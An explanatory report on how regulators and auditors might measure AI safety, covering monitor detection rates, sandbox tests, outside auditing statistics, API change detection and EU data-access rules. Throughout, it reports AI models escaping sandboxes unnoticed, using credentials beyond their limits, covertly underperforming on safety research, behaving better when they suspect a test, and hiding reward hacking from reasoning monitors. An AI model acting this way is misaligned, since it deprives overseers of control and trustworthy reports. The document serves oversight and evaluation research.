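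The 35 seconds also cover only the last stage, after somebody or something has noticed the problem and decided to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If they used the full 30 minutes and the halt then took 35 seconds, the halt would account for about 2% of the total time after the alert. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 360 actions in those 30 minutes. If no monitor raised an alert, as presumably happened with the false police tip, a fast halt would make no difference. A regulator should ask for the times from action to alert, from alert to order, and from order to halt.

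### Why a test rate is not an operating rate

Companies publish test results that closely resemble these figures. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

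The 3.1% breakout rate for Mythos 5.2 comes from a test in which Anthropic's researchers chose the scenarios and weakened the sandbox on purpose, so it is not the rate in real use. Most real tasks may offer no such opening. The real rate is roughly the share of tasks that offer an opening multiplied by the share of openings that the model takes. If one task in 10,000 offers an opening and the model takes 3.1% of them, it breaks out in about 3 tasks per million. If one task in 100 does, it breaks out in 310 per million. The test measures only the share of openings taken, so a company could cut the real rate by 99% by repairing its sandboxes without changing the test score.

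The second factor may also differ in real use, because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to know whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the tests. Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in one set of tests of a programming tool, where researchers had supplied the start of the model's work. Anthropic's automated monitoring, which reviewed outputs afterwards, found each type of violation in under 0.01% of completions. These figures measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

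Tests are still the better way to compare models on rare behaviour. They show a clear fall in the violation rate, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If only one task in 10,000 in actual use gave the model an opportunity to commit a violation, then at these rates a company would need about 260,000 tasks to expect ten violations from Mythos 5 and over 3 million to expect ten from Mythos 5.2.

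### When a low figure reflects a weak monitor

A low rate of detected misbehaviour in real use can mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a clear case in which monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable.

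If OpenAI had been required to publish the number of times its monitors caught a model deliberately doing poor work, it would have published a reassuringly low figure. As with bans, better detection could then have raised the figure, even if the behavior had become less common. Suppose a company's agents deliberately do poor work in 1,000 tasks one year and its monitor catches 5% of them, so the company reports 50. The next year they do so in 500 tasks, but a better monitor catches 40%, so the company reports 200.

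OpenAI measured the gap by giving the model equivalent tasks described in two different ways and comparing the results, a method that does not require anyone to recognise a particular answer as bad. A regulator could require companies to repeat such comparisons regularly on models they use internally. The result would be a test score, but it would show whether the operating figure can be trusted at all.

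Companies could also have outsiders measure how many violations their monitors miss. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. If a company published the share of planted violations its monitors caught, along with the number of real ones they found, readers could judge whether a low number meant that violations were rare or that the monitors missed them. Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, though, so the share would probably overstate how well the monitors work.

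### Computing power and energy

Some proposed figures measure what goes into AI development instead of how models behave. Computing power is the most common, partly because outsiders can estimate it. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that several leading companies no longer disclose how big their largest models are, how much data they were trained on or how long training took, but that independent estimates of training compute are still possible.

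These estimates may not be very accurate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. He also argued that algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power) accounts for most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

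If Kaplan is right, rules based on that threshold have a serious gap. California, New York and Illinois require a report on each new frontier model, but a model trained with less computing power does not count as one, even if it is the best in the world. The gap also grows as training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. ARI acknowledges this problem. Its blueprint uses the same threshold but would have the regulator review the number regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

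Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many experiments, even if the model it releases is small. The total computing power used for research each quarter would therefore be more informative than the amount used to train one model. Anthropic has an interest in how regulators treat computing power, but it has better data on its importance than outsiders do.

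Energy use is easier to verify than computing power, because the electricity supplier also records it. It is the right figure for planning power grids or estimating emissions. It is a weaker measure of AI progress, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. A company that switched to chips twice as efficient could double its computing without using more energy. Neither figure measures how well models behave.

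### How much of the research AI does

Companies have begun to publish figures on the automation of their own research. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) collects several. Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits in early 2025, and AI leads 26% of its AI research and development. At OpenAI, agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months.

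All three figures are hard to interpret. The share of code becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If people write 100,000 lines a month and AI writes 400,000, the AI share is 80%. If AI then writes 1.9 million lines while people still write 100,000, its output has nearly quintupled, but its share has risen only to 95%. The 26% depends on what it means to "lead" a piece of research, which is open to dispute. OpenAI's elevenfold increase could be a rise from 1 agent workday per researcher to 11, or from 10 to 110.

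People also disagree about what such figures would imply even if they were precise. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave a chance of about 50% that AI companies will fully automate their research by the end of 2028. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also covers the opposing view, in which AI remains a tool that makes researchers more productive. A high share of AI-written code fits both views, because a person could still choose every research question.

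Measures of results come closer to what a regulator wants to know. Ginns and colleagues report that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. However, separating the effect of AI from that of extra staff or chips takes judgement, and someone would have to repeat the assessment before it could serve as an operating metric.

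The definitions will matter more if the figures have consequences. IFP, a US think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and encouraging companies that exceed them to move resources to other work, such as safety. A company just over a threshold of 50% "led by AI" could get back under it by having a researcher sign off on each agent's plan. A figure drawn from server records, such as the hours agents worked without human input, would be harder to lower this way.

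## Measuring a model's behaviour from outside

Most of the figures described so far have to come from a company's own records. An outside auditor is a researcher, journalist or regulator who can only send inputs to a product and read what comes back. Auditors can often measure common behaviour this way, but rare harms and anything that depends on what real users ask are much harder to measure.

### How many questions an auditor has to ask

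Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer at a rate *p*. The chance that an auditor sees at least one in *n* independent answers is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*

If one in 10,000 of a model's answers is harmful, an auditor needs about 30,000 answers to be likely to find one. If all 30,000 are harmless, the rate of harmful answers is probably below one in 10,000.

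Measuring a change takes far more. To find out whether a rate has doubled since an update, or is twice as high at a competitor, the auditor has to compare two samples. Each needs this many answers:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The value of *a* is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist (the significance level), and *b* is 0.84 if the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For rates of one and two in 10,000, the required sample is about 235,000 answers on each side.

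| How often the behaviour occurs | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Answers needed on each side to tell it from double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

A student could check in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives in to a user's mistaken objection one time in ten or one in five. At the other end of the table, the two samples total 470,000 answers. At one cent each, these would cost $4,700, which many research groups could afford. But reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 3,900 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The auditor would therefore need a classifier, and its false alarms could easily outnumber the real cases.

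The formulas also assume that the auditor picks each question independently and at random. Suppose a chatbot can fail on only one question in 1,000, and fails on those questions 10% of the time, so that its overall failure rate is again one in 10,000. An auditor who asks 100 different questions 300 times each will collect 30,000 answers, but has only about a 10% chance of including a question that can trigger the failure. Asking 30,000 different questions once each restores the chance of seeing a failure to 95%.

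To learn how a chatbot handles a particular question, researchers still need to ask it repeatedly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend treating a model's output as a distribution, which means running the same task many times and reporting both the average and the spread. They also warn that results can be stable but wrong.

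### What people really ask

An auditor's questions are not a random sample of what people ask. As with the sandbox tests of agents, the result is a rate under chosen conditions, not prevalence. If *w* is the share of conversations on a topic and *r* is the rate of bad answers on it, then:

prevalence = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … for all topics

Outsiders can estimate each *r* by asking the model questions, but only the company knows each *w*. In the earlier example, 1% of conversations were about doses of medicine and 4% of those contained a dangerous recommendation, so the prevalence was 0.04%. An auditor who devoted half of a test to doses would find dangerous answers in 2% of the test, which is 50 times the actual prevalence.

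If the company published the share of conversations on each topic, the auditor could correct most of this error by weighting each topic's result by its share. The result would still be rough, because questions vary within a topic. For example, most people might ask about common painkillers, while the auditor tests rare drug combinations.

OpenAI's data show how much the choice of questions matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares two ways of predicting how often a new model would misbehave after release. The first used "challenging prompts", real questions that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. The second used ordinary conversations from users who let OpenAI train on their data. The researchers removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and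 had the new model write the next reply.

They then checked the predictions against real use, looking at types of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on ordinary conversations were right about whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Those based on challenging prompts were right in 7 of 13, about the same as chance. Challenging prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but a regulator who used them to judge whether a chatbot was becoming safer could easily get the direction wrong.

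Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, predictions of GPT-5.4's rates based on ordinary conversations were no better overall than assuming the rates would not change, partly because many of them barely did. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 3 in 100,000, even though they had access to conversations that outsiders will never see.

Outsiders can instead use public conversations, such as those in WildChat, which Anthropic's outside research teams had practised on. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the predictions were weaker but still informative. This is probably the best method currently available to an auditor for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

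### The app and the developer interface

Auditors often use a developer interface, or API, which lets software query a model directly. It suits large tests because a short program can send 235,000 questions, which would be impractical to type into an app. But this may test the model without the app's system prompt, memory, filters or automatic switching between models.

Testing the bare model could overstate or understate the app's risks. A system prompt with instructions on suicide might make the app safer than the bare model, while notes from months of earlier conversations might make it more likely to go along with a user's delusions.

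Even a company can struggle to reproduce its own product for testing. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training is scored), in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the product, their largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. An outsider who doesn't know how the product is built is very unlikely to be able to make such a copy.

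An app can also change when the developer interface does not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. An auditor testing Grok through the developer interface might not have noticed any of these changes.

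Testing the app itself avoids these problems but makes the results harder to explain. If a chatbot doesn't answer a dangerous question, a filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined, or the app may have cut off the reply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened. The difference matters because a business that builds on the bare model would get the model's refusals but perhaps not the app's filter.

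A sensible compromise is for the auditor to put the same few hundred questions to both the app and the developer interface. If the answers are similar, the auditor has some reason to trust a larger test through the developer interface, at least for common behaviour.

### Products that change during a test

Comparing two periods is also difficult because a product can change without notice. The best-known outside study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

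Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither could really do the task and only the default guess had changed. The researchers later added numbers that were not prime and found a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. Chauvin and colleagues add that the two versions were publicly known to be different, so the study did not detect a hidden update.

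The criticism was right about the model's abilities, but the model's behaviour did change, and software that relied on the old answers would have had a problem in June. An auditor therefore has to ask varied questions and report what changed, rather than conclude from one score that a model has become better or worse.

Some changes also last only a few days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it on April 28. An auditor who tested ChatGPT once a quarter would probably have missed that version. A daily test of a few hundred questions could have caught the flattery because it was common, but only if the questions invited it. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, collecting 235,000 answers in three days would mean asking almost one question per second.

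Researchers have since developed cheap methods for detecting that a model has changed, but these methods don't show what effect the change has. *Log Probability Tracking* uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some developer interfaces return along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token and record the logarithms of these probabilities. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests in each of two periods and compare the averages. They then repeatedly shuffle the measurements between the two periods at random. If the shuffled groups almost never differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

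The method was tested on five small open models and 290 copies of them altered to varying degrees. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at telling altered copies from unaltered ones. A method based on exam questions scored 0.88, and one that compares whole answers scored 0.67. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with the new method and $332 or $146 with the older ones.

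The researchers then monitored 189 commercial interfaces every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 interfaces from OpenAI. Almost all 37 involved open models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download a fixed copy. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Some of the 37 may therefore be false alarms, although they met a strict threshold.

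*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. This matters because only 23% of the interfaces the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return token probabilities. The method uses prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied to come first in the answer, so the first token varies even at a temperature of zero. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

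To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short inputs three times each and keep those that get different answers. They later send five of these another three times each and look for prompts that now always get the same answer. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will still give three identical answers to a given prompt a quarter of the time, but it will do so for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

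In laboratory tests, this method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while the best older text-only method cost $67 and scored 0.88. Over 23 days, the newer method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial interfaces. A public change log confirmed one of them: the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The method doesn't work when a company hides the model's reasoning, because outsiders then can't see the first token.

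Auditors can use these methods as alarms to decide when to repeat a more expensive test. The methods can't show whether a change matters, since moving a model to different chips might also set them off. They also monitor the developer interface, so they can miss a new filter or system prompt in the app. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep its answers to them constant, though it would risk embarrassment if anyone found out.

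### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently when it seems to be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and published the results in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one set of tests, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

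Considering a possibility is different from believing it or acting on it. But if suspicion does affect behaviour, it can make an outside estimate almost meaningless. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *r*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *r*₀ its rate in the others. The auditor observes:

*s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀

Suppose *s*, the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, is 96%, and the auditor observes misbehaviour in 1% of all runs. If suspicion makes no difference, the misbehaviour rate in the other 4% of runs is also 1%. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from that 4%, and the rate there is 25%. If the model misbehaves only when it suspects a test, perhaps because it assumes nobody can get hurt, the rate there is zero. Asking more questions would make the 1% estimate more precise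 but would not narrow the range from zero to 25%.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured did affect the results, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

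A small outside experiment found a large effect in the more worrying direction, with the model behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

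The work used a single task, and its author calls it tentative. But its findings fit OpenAI's results fairly well, because the added line revealed to the model what the test was measuring.

Auditors can't solve the problem by discarding answers that mention a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can do better. Anthropic used such access to examine transcripts of its own tests of Mythos 5.2, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour,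 argues that outside evaluators also need access to models' internal workings.

Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to suspect a simulation. A good result from such a model deserves much less confidence.

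When Williams and colleagues made test questions more realistic by using the beginnings of real conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. This is another reason for auditors of chatbots to start from public conversations. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because they need convincing websites, files and colleagues as well as a convincing request.

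### What outside tests can still show

CCDH researchers posing as a 13-year-old got ChatGPT to write a fictional suicide note and a five-day plan for a 500-calorie diet, sometimes by saying that the material was for a presentation. The test shows that a child could get such answers, but not how often children do.

CCDH then reported to OpenAI the 20 replies it considered most harmful, a very small test of how the company handles complaints. In two weeks OpenAI answered one report, after seven days, without identifying which one. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have handled them together. If they had been a random sample of all reports, the 95% confidence interval for the share that OpenAI answers would run from about 0.1% to 25%, which would be enough to contradict a claim that the company answers most reports. Sending 20 reports from 20 accounts in different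 weeks would take little more effort and provide much stronger evidence.

A larger audit can measure rates for particular questions. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, collecting 9,000 answers. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered any of the highest-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk.

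By the formula above, 100 answers without a failure mean that the failure rate for that question is probably below 3%. The result still applies only to 30 questions, each asked without the long conversation that might precede it in real life, and to the versions available at the time.

Outside tests are also useful for comparing models. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to get out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But these rates exclude runs in which a model refused to try, as Mythos 5.2 did in 64% of its runs. Across all runs, Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed about 16% of the time. A fair comparison would need each model's refusal rate as well as its success rate per attempt.

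### Disclosures that would make outside tests more useful

The easiest disclosure would be a version label on every answer, such as a short code that changes whenever the company alters the model, the system prompt or the filters. An auditor could then sort answers by version and avoid averaging results from different versions. During a gradual release, when some users get the new version before others, the code would also show which version each user had received. It wouldn't reveal how the model, the prompt or the filters work.

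A public change log would explain what the codes mean. Each entry could give the date, the part that changed and the effect the company expected. An entry such as "retrained biology filter, fewer false alarms" reveals little, though companies may object that details about filters would help attackers. Anthropic has already announced one such change. A log would also let researchers check their detection methods against known changes, which they were able to do for only one of the eight changes on commercial interfaces.

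Advance notice of major updates would let auditors measure the old version before it is withdrawn. Two weeks would be enough for most of the tests described here. Companies need to fix security problems immediately, so a rule would have to exempt urgent changes and require companies to log them afterwards.

Continued access to old versions would help even more, because auditors could compare two versions and repeat earlier work. Longpre and colleagues list access to an unchanging model among the things researchers often need. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeatedly gave the same labelling tasks to language models and people over several months. The models' results varied more than the people's, except for an open model that the researchers ran on their own computers, which varied less.

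Keeping old versions running costs money and uses chips that could serve customers. Some versions should not stay available to the public, including the April 2025 version that flattered users. A company could instead keep each major version for a year and give access only to approved researchers. It would also have to preserve the system prompt and filters, or the researchers would be testing something different from the product people used.

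Legal protection matters because testing for harm often means breaking a company's rules. An auditor who asks a chatbot thousands of questions about weapons looks much like someone who wants to build a weapon. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. Some researchers therefore study safer subjects. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but these tend to favour people with connections to the company.

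*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes two commitments for AI companies. They would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows their policies for reporting flaws. They would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension, either by letting universities and nonprofits vouch for the researchers or by offering a transparent way to appeal.

Criminals could pose as researchers. Vetting by universities or nonprofits reduces this risk, as does limiting protection to people who follow agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first. But vetting could exclude journalists and campaign groups without university backing. CCDH could only test how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old by pretending to be one, so a useful rule would also have to protect that kind of deception.

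## Who sees the figures and who checks them

A rule that requires a company to disclose how often its model gives dangerous answers in real use has to rely on the company's own measurement. The company draws the sample, runs the classifier and employs the people who settle doubtful cases, and it usually wants a low result. Even an honest company can get the figure wrong, because the staff who built a filter may not notice what it misses.

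Lawmakers have created or proposed four kinds of check: yearly audits, access for researchers, inspection by a regulator, and auditors who work inside the company.

### Yearly audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company picks the auditor, but it can't choose a firm that sold it related services in the previous 12 months or that has audited it for more than ten years in a row. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can demand data, enter the company's premises and question staff. It then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

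OpenAI's additional duties for ChatGPT start by January 2027, so its first audit should be due by about January 2028. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish the report and can leave out confidential information.

Because auditors work under a duty of confidentiality, they could check a company's reported rate of harmful answers by reading a sample of private conversations. Suppose a company reports that 2% of its answers about medicine doses were dangerous. The auditor reads 500 of the answers the company had marked as safe and finds that 15 of them, or 3%, were dangerous. After a few days of reading, the auditor could estimate the true rate at about 5%, more than twice the published figure, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 7%.

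However, the DSA does not require OpenAI to publish such a rate. The audit covers OpenAI's assessment of ChatGPT's risks, so the auditor may well ask about medical advice, but would check whether OpenAI assessed the risk properly, not how often the advice is wrong. Audits can also miss simpler problems. The eight social networks whose reports did not match the public database had all been subject to yearly audits since 2023.

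### Access for researchers

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers access a company's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says the data must be necessary for the research and proportionate to it, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative.

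Researchers have obtained very little this way so far. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit based in Berlin, first applied in February 2024 for data about chatbots and the European elections, but the detailed rules came into force only 20 months later. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a second application, sent to the German regulator in the first week of the new rules. The nonprofit wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search, and how many stay on Google and read the AI-written summary (an "AI Overview") above the links.

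By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers, mostly about social networks, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The law firm Matheson wrote in 2026 that the Irish regulator, which oversees many of the largest technology companies, had not yet issued a reasoned request. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to investigate AI Overviews, but the group does not seem to have published any data from Google.

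The AlgorithmWatch request would be a good template for requests about ChatGPT because Google could answer it with totals, without revealing individual searches. OpenAI could likewise tell researchers how often people click the links in ChatGPT's answers. A study of how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users would be much harder to approve, since somebody would have to read or at least classify very private conversations.

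Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on a service, and researchers don't need a regulator's approval to use it. They apply through a form on the service's own website, according to a guide from AlgorithmWatch (2025). The rule suits social networks. AlgorithmWatch's *Reality check and a special present* (2025) reports that in October 2025 several groups asked large platforms for a daily list of the most viral posts in each EU country. Chatbots have no viral posts, and the public parts of ChatGPT are mostly the directory of custom GPTs and the conversations whose links people have posted online, neither of which shows what ordinary users experience.

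Article 40(12) could still be useful if ChatGPT's answers to a researcher's own questions counted as publicly accessible data, because OpenAI would then find it harder to block large outside tests. But ChatGPT writes each answer on request, so OpenAI could argue that no data exist until somebody asks, and no court has settled the question.

Companies have also made legal rights to data hard to use. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compared the policies of 19 large services with eight provisions of Article 40, using documents from late 2024. X had closed its free programme for academics and was charging up to $5,000 a month. The study argues that companies restrict access as they come to rely more on AI, and lists eight cases where both happened at about the same time. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because these companies were launching AI features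 throughout the period. But the price increases alone show that a right to data can be of little use in practice.

### Inspection by a regulator

The Commission has powers that no researcher can match. It can demand documents, inspect a company's premises, require explanations of its algorithms and appoint outside experts to help. It can also fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

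Google gave the Commission a risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in the EU, according to MLex's *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*. AlgorithmWatch, which had complained about the launch, called the assessment's details "mysterious". The Commission could therefore judge whether Google had considered the risk to newspapers, but those who raised the issue could not.

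An inspector could in principle examine ChatGPT's conversation logs, its classifiers and the instructions given to human reviewers. The main legal uncertainty is whether the designation covers conversations that never trigger a web search. The practical difficulty is knowing what to ask for. An inspector who requests last quarter's error rate will get a number but may not learn that the company changed the definition mid-quarter.

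### Auditors inside companies

An auditor working inside the company could notice such a change when it happens. California's AB 1 would place outside evaluators inside the largest developers (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). The state has already passed laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

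Early access matters more for auditors of chatbots than for auditors of social networks, because companies delete many private conversations after a while. Suppose a company replaces its classifier in March and its rate of harmful answers halves. An embedded auditor could have both classifiers run on the same 10,000 conversations that week. If an auditor comes only once a year, in December, the conversations and perhaps the old classifier may be gone.

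Embedded auditors are also the only ones of the four who would routinely see how a company uses unreleased models. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the attack on Hugging Face could count the agents that took part, which nobody outside the company could have done. But they came after the event and depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas a law could give evaluators a right to be there.

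Auditors who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the staff do. They may also depend on the company for their next contract. A rule could limit both risks by having the regulator choose the auditors, move them after a few years and let them report directly to the state.

### How a required figure can go wrong

A company has a reason to lower a figure that affects its reputation or legal position, and reducing the harm is only one way to do so. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers about medicine doses in spring, and the company detects and reports 900 of them. In autumn the company reports 360. The table shows four possible explanations for the drop.

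| What changed | Dangerous answers | Answers that meet the definition | Share of those detected | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot improved | 400 | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| The company now counts only doses above twice the maximum | 1,000 | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| The company switched to a weaker classifier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 36% | 360 |
| The company trained the chatbot against the classifier, and the chatbot learned wording that the classifier misses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 36% | 360 |

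A reader could spot the new definition if the company published both versions. An auditor could expose the weaker classifier by running it on the spring answers, where it would find only about 360 of the 1,000. That test would not reveal the effect of the training, because in that case the classifier would still find 900 of the spring answers. To detect that effect, someone would have to read a fresh sample of answers from autumn.

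Developers may train a model this way without intending to deceive anyone. They often use classifiers in training to make a model safer, and may believe that a falling count means the training worked.

Google reported a real example of this kind in October 2026, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026); Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or shortcuts to a high score. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model then discussed shortcuts less openly, using related terms 61% less often. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

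These percentages measure different things, so it helps to convert them to counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at first and the number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did.

| | Beginning of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The model must also have used fewer of the telltale terms each time it mentioned a shortcut. A company that published the frequency of those terms would have reported a 61% improvement while the problem got worse.

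In a comparable run after Google removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, the terms stayed about equally common throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

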